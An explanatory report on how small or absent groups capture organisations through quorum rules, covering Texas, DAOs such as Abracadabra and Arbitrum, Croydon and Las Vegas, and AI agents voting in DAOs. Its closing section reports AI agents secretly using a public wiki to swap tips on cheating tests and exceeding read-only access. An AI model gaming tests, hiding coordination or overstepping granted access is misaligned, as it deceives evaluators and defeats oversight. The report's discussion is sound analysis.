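The Texas Constitution requires two-thirds of each chamber's members to be present to do business, while most states require only a simple majority (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The Texas House has 150 members, so it needs 100 present, and 51 absentees can stop it from doing business.

In the summer of 2025, Texas Republicans wanted to redraw the state's congressional districts to gain up to five seats in Congress. On 3 August, more than 50 Democrats in the Texas House left the state to prevent a vote. On the day they ended the walkout, a preliminary roll call showed 120 members present, including 32 Democrats, and 30 Democrats still absent (Oppenheim, 2025, *Texas Democrats return to state, clearing way for new congressional maps*). The 88 Republicans were a majority of the 150-member House but 12 short of the 100 needed for a quorum. If a quorum had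 required only a simple majority, they could have passed the map with every Democrat gone.

The constitution lets the members who remained compel absent colleagues to attend, and they voted 85 to 6 to have the absentees arrested (The Texas Tribune, 2025, *Texas House issues arrest warrants for Democrats who left state*). But the warrants were civil and had no force outside Texas, and most of the absentees had gone to Illinois, New York or Massachusetts. State leaders also tried to extradite members from Illinois and opened investigations (HPPR, 2025). The governor, Greg Abbott, asked the Texas Supreme Court to remove the Democrats' leader, Gene Wu, from office, and the attorney general asked it to remove 13 members (Kupfer, 2026, *Texas Supreme Court rejects attempt to expel Democrats for blocking gerrymander*).

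The 15-day walkout outlasted the special session that Abbott had called, but he immediately called another with nearly the same agenda. Enough Democrats returned on 18 August to restore the quorum. The House passed the map soon afterward, Abbott signed it on 29 August, and Texas used it in the 2026 midterm elections.

In April 2026 a House committee also charged most of the absentees $8,354 each, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The charge covered $6,000 for 12 days of absence plus a share of what the police had spent trying to bring them back. It exceeded a member's annual salary of $7,200. The 53 members owed $421,890 in total. The House had already adopted harsher rules for future walkouts, though The Texas Tribune (2025) called the rules largely symbolic. A member who misses more than three days in a row can now lose two years of seniority for each further day.

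Abbott argued that if a small group could stop one session, it could stop every session and might bankrupt the state. Wu replied that he was representing his constituents by refusing to let the House pass a law they opposed. The Texas Supreme Court declined to remove anyone and did not decide who was right. Chief Justice Blacklock (2026) wrote in *In Re State of Texas* that the House had restored its quorum by political means, without help from the courts. Sullivan wrote in a separate opinion, *In re Greg Abbott*, that the court should be ready to consider removals if lawmakers break quorum again.

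The absent members stopped the House from acting but gained no power to act themselves. They could delay the map, but they couldn't amend it, pass a bill of their own, spend money or appoint anyone. They also stopped all the House's other business, including bills they may have supported. The majority kept its offices and got its map within four weeks.

Obstruction can still help people keep authority they already have. Suppose a club's officers stay in office until the members elect successors. If the officers and their friends can keep attendance at the annual meeting below the quorum, the members cannot elect anyone to replace them.

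### Lowering the requirement: Abracadabra, 2026

Abracadabra was a lending project that issued a stablecoin called Magic Internet Money, or MIM. Its members voted with a token called SPELL, and a decision needed 3 billion SPELL tokens. The project had once held about $6 billion, but three hacks between January 2024 and October 2025 left it with about $21 million in bad debt.

In June 2026, members of the DAO that governs Abracadabra voted on who should run it. *Proposal for the Strategic Transition and Stewardship of Abracadabra and $SPELL*, published by 0xmerlin.eth, proposed that a new group led by an entity called Anubis take over daily operations and manage the treasury. The DAO would remain the governing body, and the new managers would report on how they used the money. Voting lasted two days. Supporters cast 5.51 billion SPELL, well over the quorum, and nobody voted against. *Abracadabra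 blames hacks for shutdown amid ‘looting’ claims* (Harrison, 2026) reports that only two voters took part.

Control of the treasury therefore changed hands under the original quorum, before anyone lowered it. The two voters may have had good reasons to bring in new managers for a failing project, so their small number doesn't show that the June decision was capture.

The treasury's later transactions raised more serious doubts. Within days, treasury wallets sold about $500,000 worth of MIM, White reports, and in July wallets that the project controlled moved about $8.3 million with no public explanation. One commentator, Mikko Ohtamaa, called this "treasury looting." The money may have had a legitimate use, but the managers had promised to report on this kind of spending.

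In late September the project proposed to shut down. According to the proposal, 22 million MIM had only $900,000 in usable backing, or about four cents for each coin meant to be worth a dollar. The proposal drew just over 100 million SPELL in votes, around 3% of the quorum, and failed.

*Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the same plan came back in October, unchanged except that its text lowered the quorum to 300 million SPELL. There were again two voters, the proposer with 100 million SPELL and the project's own treasury wallet with 296 million. Without the treasury's votes, the plan would have missed even the lower quorum. Snapshot, the outside website that hosted the vote, still shows the plan as rejected, but the organizers treat it as passed.

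They justified the change by saying that only a little over 1 billion SPELL existed, so nobody could meet a quorum of 3 billion, and keeping it would paralyze the project. They said they could not correct the setting on Snapshot because former team members held the necessary keys and were "not reachable." They called the new quorum, about 30% of the supply, normal. They also warned that users might otherwise force a liquidation through the courts, which would cost everyone more.

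If the supply figure is right, the organizers had a good reason to change the quorum, since an unreachable quorum only prevents decisions. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the 5.51 billion SPELL that two voters had cast four months earlier. DefiLlama's *Magic Internet Money* also lists votes of between 5.7 and 9 billion SPELL in February and March 2025. The organizers may have been counting only some of the tokens.

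Even if the old quorum had become impossible to meet, the proposal relied on a lower one that members had never approved. An organization would normally change its quorum under the existing rule first, then use the new one. If it can't, the organizers need other evidence of consent. Votes from the treasury are poor evidence because the treasury belongs to the whole DAO, so whoever operates its wallet is voting with everybody's tokens.

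Members of another DAO handled a similar problem more openly. In the forum thread *[RFC] Emergency Quorum Adjustment*, they discussed a temporary quorum cut as a separate proposal, meant to stop critical decisions from failing for lack of turnout. A supporter argued that the cut did not affect security because a proposal would still need the same level of approval. That goes too far, because if almost nobody else votes, halving the quorum halves the number of tokens a hostile group needs. Still, members could judge the new quorum separately from the decisions it would make easier to pass.

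It is still uncertain whether Abracadabra's shutdown was against its members' interests, because closing an insolvent project may be the best option left. MIM holders had the most to lose, but they had no vote unless they also held SPELL. The organizers left the $8.3 million moved in July out of their estimate of what MIM holders could recover. If all of it were still available, each MIM coin would be backed by about 42 cents instead of four.

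### A valid but nearly empty meeting: Croydon, 2022

Croydon, New Hampshire, has about 800 residents and sets its budgets at annual meetings that any registered voter can attend. Usually only 5 to 10% of them do, according to NHPR (2022), the state's public radio station. *Slashed Croydon School budget restored on new vote Saturday* (West, 2022) reports that 34 people came to the school meeting on 12 March 2022. The school board had proposed a budget of just over $1.7 million. Ian Underwood, an elected town official, made a motion from the floor to cut it to $800,000, which passed 20 to 14.

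The town had 565 registered voters, and 3.5% of them cut the budget by more than half. Six more votes against the motion would have produced a tie and defeated it.

The budget covered a village school with about two dozen young children and tuition for older students at schools elsewhere. To stay within $800,000, the school board planned to hand the village school to a private contractor and to pay only about half of what nearby public schools charged for each older student. Many parents would have had to pay thousands of dollars themselves (*One small step for democracy in a ‘Live Free or Die’ town* (2022)).

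Voters had no warning of the motion, and the advertised budget was the larger one. Underwood's wife, Jody, chaired the school board and knew about the plan. She said in NHPR's *In Croydon, school budget cuts prompt a reckoning* (2022) that she hadn't expected it to pass and didn't think she had a duty to tell the public. Even a rule like California's, which limits some poorly attended meetings to matters in the notice, might not have prevented the cut, because voters knew the meeting would set a school budget.

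Supporters answered that they had followed the rules, and even some critics accepted that the vote was legal. "The public voted," said Jim Peschke, a former school board member, who pointed out that nobody had stopped the others from coming. Underwood argued that school spending had risen while results had not. He and his wife belonged to the Free State Project, which encourages libertarians to move to New Hampshire, but he said people outside the movement had backed the cut too. Ron Leslie, a longtime resident, objected that voters had been given too little notice of such a large change.

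Peschke was right about the procedure, but people who skip a routine budget meeting have not agreed to whatever the attendees decide. Valley News (2022) reported that about 75 people came to a school board meeting two days later to oppose the cut, which suggests that many of those who stayed away had not agreed to it.

State law gave residents one way to reverse the March decision, which was to petition for a special meeting. The result would count only if at least half the registered voters cast ballots. More than 100 voters signed the petition, according to a resident's letter reproduced on a local blog in *Correcting Some "Facts" Again* (Jim, 2022). The petitioners needed 283 people to come, more than eight times the attendance in March. They knocked on doors, made phone calls and put up signs.

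Underwood, Peschke and others urged their supporters to stay home. This was the same tactic used in Texas, but here it protected a decision that a tiny meeting had already made. As with the imagined society selling its hall, any opponents who attended would have helped make the meeting valid.

On 7 May, 379 people voted, and they restored the budget by 377 to 2. The margin exaggerates the town's agreement, since most opponents had deliberately stayed away. However, new registrations had raised the electorate to 635, according to Valley News (2022), so about 59% of all registered voters had backed the larger budget. Even if everyone who stayed home had voted against it, it would have passed by 377 to 258.

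Absent members rarely leave such clear evidence of what they want. Because of that evidence, the March vote is the closest of these cases to capture through a thinly attended vote, though it involved only one decision. The 20 voters took no offices and moved no money to themselves, apart from lower taxes that other property owners would have shared.

Some residents thought the second vote set a bad example. Joe Marko, another town official who had supported the cut, said everyone at the May meeting should have come in March. Attendance did improve, but by less than the May turnout might suggest. About 120 people came to the 2023 school meeting, roughly triple the previous year's number, according to NHPR's *A changing of the guard in Croydon* (2023). That was less than a fifth of the voters registered the previous May. The town's elections drew more people, and Jody Underwood lost her school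 board seat by 229 votes to 36 (NHPR, 2023).

### Elections won by fraud: the Las Vegas homeowners' associations

The surprising result in Croydon came from legitimate votes that were counted honestly. A series of takeovers in Las Vegas also happened through small local elections, but the winners of those elections cheated.

Condominium owners in the United States usually belong to a homeowners' association and elect a board to manage the shared property. Between 2003 and 2009, Leon Benzer, a construction company owner, worked with others to control the boards at more than 10 condominium complexes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Las Vegas Attorney and Three Others Convicted*. They wanted the boards to hire his company for repairs and an associate's law firm for lawsuits over building defects.

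Board members could choose contractors and lawyers only because they held elected seats, but the candidates won those seats through fraud. Some were straw owners, who had put their names on homes for the benefit of others in the scheme, and forged ballots helped them win. Benzer also paid board members to favor his company, which received more than $7 million in contracts from one association alone.

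Courts convicted 42 people over the $58 million scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Construction Boss Sentenced to More Than 15 Years*. Benzer pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 188 months in prison and ordered him to repay about $13.3 million. President Joe Biden commuted his sentence in December 2024 (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Biden commutes sentence for Las Vegas HOA takeover crime leader*).

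Anyone may buy a home and run for the board, and a candidate who wins honestly with a handful of votes has the same powers as one who wins with hundreds. The Las Vegas convictions concerned deception, and the prosecutors' accounts give no turnout figures, so the case is weak evidence that low turnout may have made the fraud easier. A higher quorum might not have helped much, because forged ballots can count toward it.

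### Why a high quorum can prevent capture and cause paralysis

If Croydon had required half its voters to attend the March meeting, the 34 people there could not have cut the budget, but they could not have approved one either. Most other annual meetings would also have been unable to approve a budget under that rule, since usual attendance is 5 to 10%. A high quorum forces a small group to involve outsiders who may object, but people with routine business must also bring in more voters.

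In April 2025, a DAO voted on whether to end a payment contract with a supplier that had finished its work. The page for Gitcoin's *Revoke Wonderland Vesting Contract* (2025) records 1.27 million tokens in favor and about 31 against. The proposal failed because the quorum was 2.5 million tokens.

Raising a quorum also makes obstruction easier. In a chamber of 150 members, 75 must stay away to prevent a simple-majority quorum of 76. At the Texas requirement of 100, 51 absences are enough. If the quorum were 135, just 16 people could stop all business, and the rest might have to offer them something to come back.

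One possible compromise is a quorum that changes with participation. *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO*, a 2026 proposal, would base the quorum on delegated tokens instead of all tokens, within a fixed minimum and maximum. The minimum would prevent a handful of votes from meeting the quorum, and the maximum would keep it within reach. According to the proposal, this could give large delegates more influence. Two large holders may also be able to meet even a high quorum by themselves, as the June vote at Abracadabra showed.

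Another option is to count proxies as present, as companies do. That helps when members are busy, but not when they refuse to take part, and some bodies may not be allowed to do it. A federal appeals court recently held that the US House of Representatives had violated the Constitution by counting absent members toward its quorum, according to *5th Circ* (Davidson, 2026).

A high quorum also favors whatever decision is already in force. New Hampshire's rule let 34 people make Croydon's decision but required 283 to reconsider it. Such a difference is reasonable, because without it the losing side could demand a new vote after every meeting. But it also lets a group that wins a surprise vote keep the result by persuading enough people to stay home.

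## Do AI agents already vote, and can they hold office?

People cast the votes in Texas and Croydon, but AI agents have already voted in at least one large DAO. In 2025 about 150 of them helped decide how to cast 7 million votes at Arbitrum, which governs a network built on top of Ethereum. Within months, Arbitrum's members cut that voting power by more than 98%. Getting software onto a company's board would be harder, because Delaware and UK law require human directors.

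### Four roles for AI in a vote

AI systems can have very different amounts of power over a vote. Suppose a DAO is deciding whether to pay $50,000 for a security audit. A summarizer tells members what the audit would cover and cost. An assistant recommends voting no, but the member still casts the vote. A delegate votes by itself under a person's instructions, such as opposing any expense above $20,000. An agent with little supervision may control tokens or a wallet, decide for itself how to vote, and write the next proposal.

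Unlike a summarizer or assistant, a delegate has formal authority, because the DAO's software counts its votes. A misleading summary could still change many votes.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) similarly distinguishes four kinds of software: programs that only read a blockchain, those that draft transactions, those that act with delegated permission, and those that sign transactions on their own. Signing requires a private key, a secret code that authorizes transactions from an address. Whoever has the key controls the assets, and nobody can reverse a completed transaction. Newer kinds of account let an owner give an agent limited permission and revoke it later. An agent that can vote with someone's tokens but can't move them therefore poses much less risk to the owner than one that holds the key.

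### Event Horizon's agents at Arbitrum

In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO delegated 7 million ARB, its governance token, from its treasury to a public voting pool run by a project called Event Horizon. The delegation was for one year, and the pool was meant to give small holders a reason to vote. According to L2BEAT, a delegate that had supported the plan, the pool became Arbitrum's 19th largest delegate, almost entirely because of the treasury's tokens.

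Event Horizon reported only 10 to 15 voters per proposal in the first six months. A critic in the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates* counted 16 on average, many of them already delegates. The project had estimated that it could attract more than 2,600. The pool voted as a single bloc, so if a simple majority decided its position, eight people out of 15 could direct all 7 million votes.

Event Horizon concluded that people wanted influence but didn't want to read proposals and forum arguments, so it gave each user an AI agent. After the user answered a few questions, which took less than two minutes, the agent voted on every proposal. It considered both the proposal's text and the forum discussion, and wrote a rationale for each vote. Users could see in advance how their agent would vote and step in. Event Horizon had more than 150 agents within two weeks.

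These agents were delegates, because they voted under a person's instructions and their votes helped determine what the pool did. A separate group of signers, not the agents or Event Horizon, held the tokens and could veto the pool's votes. Event Horizon also offered to have the pool abstain from contentious votes it was likely to decide.

Event Horizon argued that it doesn't matter who casts a vote as long as it expresses what the user wants. It asked whether people would prefer 10 humans voting manually or 10,000 agents voting with 90% accuracy. The 90% was hypothetical, and accuracy would be hard to measure, because someone who spends two minutes on setup may have no opinion about most later proposals. An agent also keeps voting even if its user never returns. The increase from about 10 voters to 150 shows that many more people were willing to set up an agent, but not that more people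 were following Arbitrum's decisions.

In May 2025 L2BEAT asked members to decide whether the pool should keep its votes. It thought AI voting was worth trying, but pointed out that the DAO had approved the 7 million ARB for a different experiment. Members chose to cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB, and the signers began returning the other 6.9 million to the treasury, according to the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. Event Horizon had calculated that each of its voters represented about 43,000 ARB, worth roughly $21,500 at the price it used. After the cut, the same number of voters would each represent about 600 ARB, or $300.

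Several delegates who voted for the cut favored AI agents. One described himself as "bullish" on them but complained that the DAO had set no targets for the experiment. Another, ITU Blockchain, objected that members had never endorsed the change to AI. Their main complaints, about consent and the number of votes, would have applied equally if Event Horizon had hired 150 people to vote.

### How common are voting agents?

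Few other projects appear to let AI agents vote. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data up to 1 September 2026, examined 855 projects that combine blockchains and AI. Of the 750 with a usable description, 91 mentioned governance, 44 of them in the same sentence as an agent. In most of those 44, "governance" meant only that the project's token carried votes or that rules limited what agents could do. Only 10 described agents that take part in governance, including a voting delegate called Governatooorr and an agent "CEO."

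The count of 10 may include projects without working systems, because the researchers classified projects by their descriptions. The survey would also miss people who privately use an agent to vote with their own tokens. It is therefore better evidence that few projects offer voting agents as a product than that few agents vote.

The survey also measured how much money agents spent through x402, a payment system that lets software pay other software. One version of x402 on one blockchain handled 432,913 payments through 1 September 2026, totaling $130,171, about 3% of what BonkDAO's attacker spent on votes. The median payment was about a tenth of a cent. The monthly number of payments peaked at 240,098 in March 2026 and fell to 1,098 in August. Agents can also pay in other ways, so their total spending is higher, but these records show very little of the kind of spending a token takeover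 requires.

Some of the first tools for DAO voters have closed, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*. x23.ai, which used AI to summarize proposals and track delegates across 29 DAOs, shut down in September 2025 to look for a more profitable business. The voting website Tally announced in March 2026 that it was closing. Polkassembly, the main voting website for the Polkadot blockchain, went into archive mode after failing to win further funding.

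These services mostly informed voters or hosted votes, and they seem to have closed mainly for financial reasons, so their failure is weak evidence about whether AI agents can vote well. The same account says Event Horizon's delegation expired without renewal, but members had already voted to take back nearly all of it.

### Near's digital twins and Buterin's proposal

Near, another blockchain project, has announced much more than it has released. In July 2025 Lane Rettig, who works on its governance, said in a talk that Near was building an "AI President" (Rettig (2025), in *H-AI-L to the Chief*). NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* was more modest, with a dashboard for evaluating proposals due by the end of 2025, an AI delegate due in the first quarter of 2026, and a "manager agent" due in the second.

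The delegate would start as a single agent that votes according to the dashboard's evaluations. Users could later copy it and personalize it with private information about themselves, creating a kind of digital twin, a simulation of a person that can stand in for them. Digital twins are a decades-old idea, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* argues that only large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have made them practical for individual people.

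Near released an early version of the dashboard. The AI delegate doesn't appear in NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* for 2026, or in the plan for April to December 2026 from House of Stake, the body through which Near's token holders vote. A separate team was responsible for the AI products, so the omissions don't prove that Near has dropped the idea. House of Stake paused its program of officially endorsed human delegates because only 56 of the 425 addresses that had locked up tokens had chosen one. An AI delegate might not attract votes any more easily.

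The manager agent would have more power than a delegate, although the roadmap says it would only determine "who makes decisions," not make them itself. It would add and remove members of committees and other groups. Whoever controls membership can influence every later vote, so this role is closer to holding an office than to casting a ballot. A developer had already built a prototype that approved or rejected membership requests. The people it admitted could then receive permission to vote on proposals that execute automatically. The roadmap says such an agent would let a DAO hand decisions to small groups "without worrying about capture," but that would be true only if nobody could mislead the agent or change its instructions.

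In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed personal AI agents that would learn from a user's past actions and vote for them. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees with him that low turnout and dominant token holders are problems, but wants people to keep voting themselves, with cryptography protecting their votes. BeTrueCore is promoting its own voting system, so it has an interest in the argument. In practice, the agents would have the least data on the people who most need them, since many of those people have voted once or never.

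### Can an AI agent vote the way members do?

The most detailed test of an AI voter used past decisions, so the agent cast no real votes. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) gave the agent 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs (Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura) and compared its choice on each with the option that had won.

The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was already dated by 2025. Separate tools gave it the proposal and earlier votes, the tone of the forum discussion, how voting had developed over time, and changes in the token's price and in the money deposited with the project. Its instructions were to pick the option that would do most for the organization's long-term growth and to treat the running vote total as information rather than an answer to copy.

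The agent picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, while humans who had voted at least five times averaged 76.6%. The researchers concluded that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

The agent had seen much of the voting before it chose, but this seems to have made little difference, because it still matched 91.7% of outcomes when the researchers withheld the discussion and the running total. Some of those outcomes may have been in the model's training data, since the proposals and results were public.

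A bigger problem is that most of the proposals were easy to predict. The winning option received 94% of the votes cast on average, and the median was 99%. About three-quarters of the proposals offered a simple choice about whether to make a change, and on those the agent matched 99.1% of outcomes and humans 94.3%. On simple proposals that did not call for a change, the agent matched only 63.7% and humans 61.2%. Weighting each type of proposal by how often it occurred gives an overall human figure of about 88%, much closer to the agent's 92.5%. The published human average is lower, probably because it counts every voter equally, however many times they voted.

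The agent did much worse on close votes, where an extra vote is most likely to matter. In the 156 cases where the winning option got at most 60% of the votes, it matched the outcome 54.2% of the time. Even when there were just two main options, the figure was 58.1%, not much better than a coin toss.

A high score wouldn't show good judgment, because the test counts the majority's choice as correct. The attacker at Synthetify cast the only vote, so an agent would have been marked right for voting to hand over the assets and wrong if it had noticed the danger and voted no. To test judgment, researchers would need proposals that experts had assessed independently, including some harmful ones that passed.

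The researchers also checked whether token prices rose after the agent's choices. For simple proposals to make a change, the price rose in 45.9% of the cases where the agent had backed the option, compared with 45.7% of the cases where the DAO had adopted it. The agent and the voters had nearly always chosen the same option, so the two figures could hardly have differed. They are therefore weak support for the researchers' interpretation that the agent's decisions made economic sense.

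### AI in company voting

In companies, AI mostly advises the people who vote. The biggest known example is JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion. In January 2026 it stopped using two firms for its U.S. voting, ISS and Glass Lewis, whose recommendations had helped Engine No. 1 at Exxon (Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026)). It replaced them with its own AI system, Proxy IQ, and planned to complete the change in the first quarter, according to Banking Dive.

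JPMorgan's Proxy IQ is an assistant that makes recommendations to portfolio managers, according to Private Banker International, although Fortune (2026) wrote that JPMorgan would rely "solely" on the system, which could suggest that AI now casts the votes. It works on a far larger scale than Event Horizon's agents did. According to a JPMorgan memo quoted by The Daily Upside, it "aggregates and analyzes proprietary data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings."

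If each of those 3,000 meetings had ten items on the agenda, JPMorgan would face 30,000 votes a year, many of them within a few months in spring. No manager could study every one closely, which is why fund managers paid outside advisers. With Proxy IQ, JPMorgan produces that advice in-house and can examine and change how the system reaches its recommendations. Outsiders may find it harder to learn why the firm voted a certain way than when ISS or Glass Lewis sold the same advice to many investors.

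JPMorgan remains legally responsible for its votes. A rule that the SEC adopted in 2003 requires investment advisers who vote their clients' shares to have written policies for doing so in the clients' best interest. An adviser can't transfer that duty to software any more than it could to ISS. If a manager approves every recommendation without reading it, the manager is still responsible, but in practice the software's recommendations determine the votes.

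A shareholder also cannot formally appoint an AI agent as a proxy in Delaware, where the law lets a shareholder authorize "another person" to vote. An agent can still prepare or submit a shareholder's voting instructions, but the vote is then the shareholder's.

### Who may be a director

Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every corporate director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. An AI agent can't take a board seat there, however many shares its operator controls. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so the others can be companies. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule requiring every director to be human, with some exceptions, but left the government to decide when it would take effect. Neither version lets software be a director, because software is not a legal person of any kind.

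These rules ensure that somebody can be held responsible. A court can order a human director to repay money or ban them from running companies, and some offenses carry prison sentences. Such penalties would have little effect on a program. But the rules don't prevent a director from following an AI system's advice on every question. When a board usually follows someone's instructions, British law can treat that person as a "shadow director" with some of a director's duties. The label applies only to a person, so if the instructions came from software, a court would have to look for whoever operates it.

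DAOs have no equivalent check, because their software verifies an address's voting power and signature, not who or what controls the address. The same is usually true of a DAO's offices. If members choose an address as their delegate, treasury signer or veto holder, whoever controls its private key can exercise that power. The rules that let anonymous buyers take over Synthetify and Neutron would also have let an AI agent do so.

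A blockchain standard called ERC-8004 now lets AI agents register an identity. Shen and colleagues found that 321,100 addresses had made 530,266 registrations by 1 September 2026. But anyone can register, and on one blockchain 54 addresses had registered about 33 agents each. A registration gives an agent a permanent name, but it doesn't prove that a working agent exists or identify a person who will be accountable for it.

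### Could a company belong to no one?

Software can hold tokens through a blockchain address, but it would need a legal entity to rent an office, open an ordinary bank account or sue anyone. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already let software use one.

His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a type of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern imagined a person who forms an LLC and adopts an agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. The person then withdraws. If the LLC survives without members, the agreement still applies, and the program's decisions are the company's decisions. The company could own property, sign contracts and go to court.

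In this argument, the program gets most of the practical benefits of legal personhood without becoming a legal person, because the company is one. No legislature or court has to recognize the program at all. A corporation would still need a human on its board under Delaware's rule.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern and found the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that software could lawfully control most kinds of legal entity in most countries, not just American LLCs. He expected such entities to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest would help most. A company's identity would also let the software trade without anyone realizing that no human was in charge.

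LoPucki doubted that a ban would work. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones no human controlled. States and countries also compete for company registrations, and an entity banned in one place can move to another.

The main legal objection is that an LLC may not survive without members. Many states dissolve an LLC without members after a set period, often 90 days, unless somebody joins. Bayern thought a carefully written agreement could avoid this in some states. Matthew Scherer disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes in a way legislators never intended. Scherer's prediction is more plausible. A court asked to enforce an agreement with no living party behind it has several ways to refuse, and could also hold the founder responsible for what the program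 did.

Even if Bayern is right about the statutes, the company would still have to deal with banks, tax authorities and others that expect a human to sign forms and answer questions. LoPucki's prediction about crime is harder to assess, because criminals already hide behind shell companies with human owners, and removing the last human might not help them much. His point about hidden control is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on memberless companies. A person can own an ordinary LLC and secretly let an AI agent make all its decisions.

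### State laws on AI personhood

Some states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to animals and features of the environment. Utah's 2024 law bars its government bodies, including courts, from recognizing AI as a person.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, denying them personhood and stopping them from owning property. It would also bar them from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. This ban matters most for formal office, because existing rules that require directors to be human generally don't cover the managers of an LLC.

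A law that only denies personhood to AI doesn't clearly answer Bayern's argument, in which the legal person is the company. A ban on AI managers comes closer to answering it, but a court would still have to decide whether a program counts as a manager if the operating agreement requires everyone to obey it. Neither kind of law would change how a DAO's software counts votes. If an agent in Ohio voted with tokens, the blockchain would record the vote as usual, and the state could act only against a person or company it could identify.

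## Would AI agents make this kind of capture easier?

There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent capturing an organization through a vote. None has turned up in research on agents and blockchains or in accounts of the 2026 DAO takeovers. An AI agent could still have carried out one of those takeovers, because most of the attackers remain unnamed.

Researchers worry that people might direct agents to seek control, that many members might rely on similar agents that make the same mistake, and that an agent might end up with authority its users never meant to give it.

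### People who direct agents to seek control

Someone who wants an organization's money could use AI agents much as an earlier attacker might have used hired helpers. Alqithami warns of vote manipulation, fake identities and influence concentrating among those who control the most capable agents. No recorded case or experiment supports this argument. The closest case is the Neutron proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover," but nobody has shown that an agent took part in it.

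People have taken over DAOs without any known help from AI, so agents would matter mainly by making attempts more frequent or more likely to succeed. DAOs have few rules aimed specifically at agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) reports that no current DAO caps the voting power of AI agents. A cap would be hard to enforce because the software can't tell which addresses belong to agents. Arbitrum's members were able to cut the votes of Event Horizon's agents because the project had announced what it was doing, but someone using agents to take over a DAO would have no reason to announce it.

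### Many agents that make the same mistake

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more often than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if they all copy one member's vote, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

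AI agents built on the same model may be closer to the 101 copies. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the mathematics. Suppose there are N agents, each right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of the share of agents that are right is then

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks toward zero as the group grows, so the share of correct votes settles near p and the majority is almost always right. If ρ is above zero, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many agents vote. A group of N correlated agents has the same variance as about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, 100 agents are equivalent to about 4.8 independent voters, and 10,000 agents are equivalent to about 5.

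Real models seem to share errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites a study of AI panels that evaluate other systems' work. The study's title, "Nine judges, two effective votes," summarizes its result. By the formula above, two effective votes from nine judges would mean a correlation of about 0.44.

In Event Horizon's hypothetical, 10,000 agents each vote as their users would want 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, about 1,000 agents would get each proposal wrong, and the other 9,000 would normally outvote them. If they all made the same errors, all 10,000 would vote against their users' wishes on one proposal in ten. Requiring a two-thirds majority wouldn't help, because the mistaken votes would be unanimous. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) is about how shared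 errors affect the size of the majority a committee should require.

Letting the agents discuss a question first may not reduce their shared errors and could amplify them. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a paper on AI panels that settle bets on real events, treats the effect of discussion on these errors as an open question.

The instructions users give could also make agents more alike. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model voted yes or no on policy proposals on behalf of people described in short biographies. It voted either as a delegate, doing what the person would want, or as a trustee, serving the person's long-term interests. The model sometimes voted differently in the two roles for the same person. A trustee has to judge what is good for someone, and members who use the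 same model would probably get similar judgments.

Experiments have shown shared errors, but there is no recorded case in which such errors let someone capture an organization. A shared error would amount to capture only if it concerned a proposal that gave somebody control against most members' interests.

Human voters often don't decide independently either. Many investment funds have long followed the same two proxy advisers, and in the typical DAO the two largest delegates hold more than half the delegated votes. A group of agents equivalent to five independent voters might be no worse.

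### Agents with more authority than anyone intended

Users could give an agent more authority than they realize, or an agent could go beyond what they allowed. Some designs give agents a great deal of authority from the start. *Slaying the Dragon* describes Ailve DAO, a proposed system in which an AI agent manages every proposal, can control the result of a vote and pays out money automatically. Other projects advertise agents that study past participation and recommend changes to the voting rules, but Shen and colleagues, in *Web3 x AI Agents*, could not verify any working system that has them.

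The closest recorded event also happened at Arbitrum, where Event Horizon's agents acquired influence that the members had not approved. But Event Horizon's staff, not the agents, decided to acquire it.

Members may also find it hard to know in advance what they are authorizing. If a simple program is written to vote against every expense above $20,000, an expert can prove that it will always do so. Xia and colleagues point out that current methods can't prove this for a large language model. Members can test the model on past proposals, but it may treat an unusual one differently.

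No experiment has shown an agent gaining formal authority in this way, but there is recent evidence that agents sometimes do things their developers did not intend.

### The DseWiki incident

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, which anyone can edit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to it in May and June 2026. They used it as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI was giving them. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Business Today (2026) reported that the agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet.

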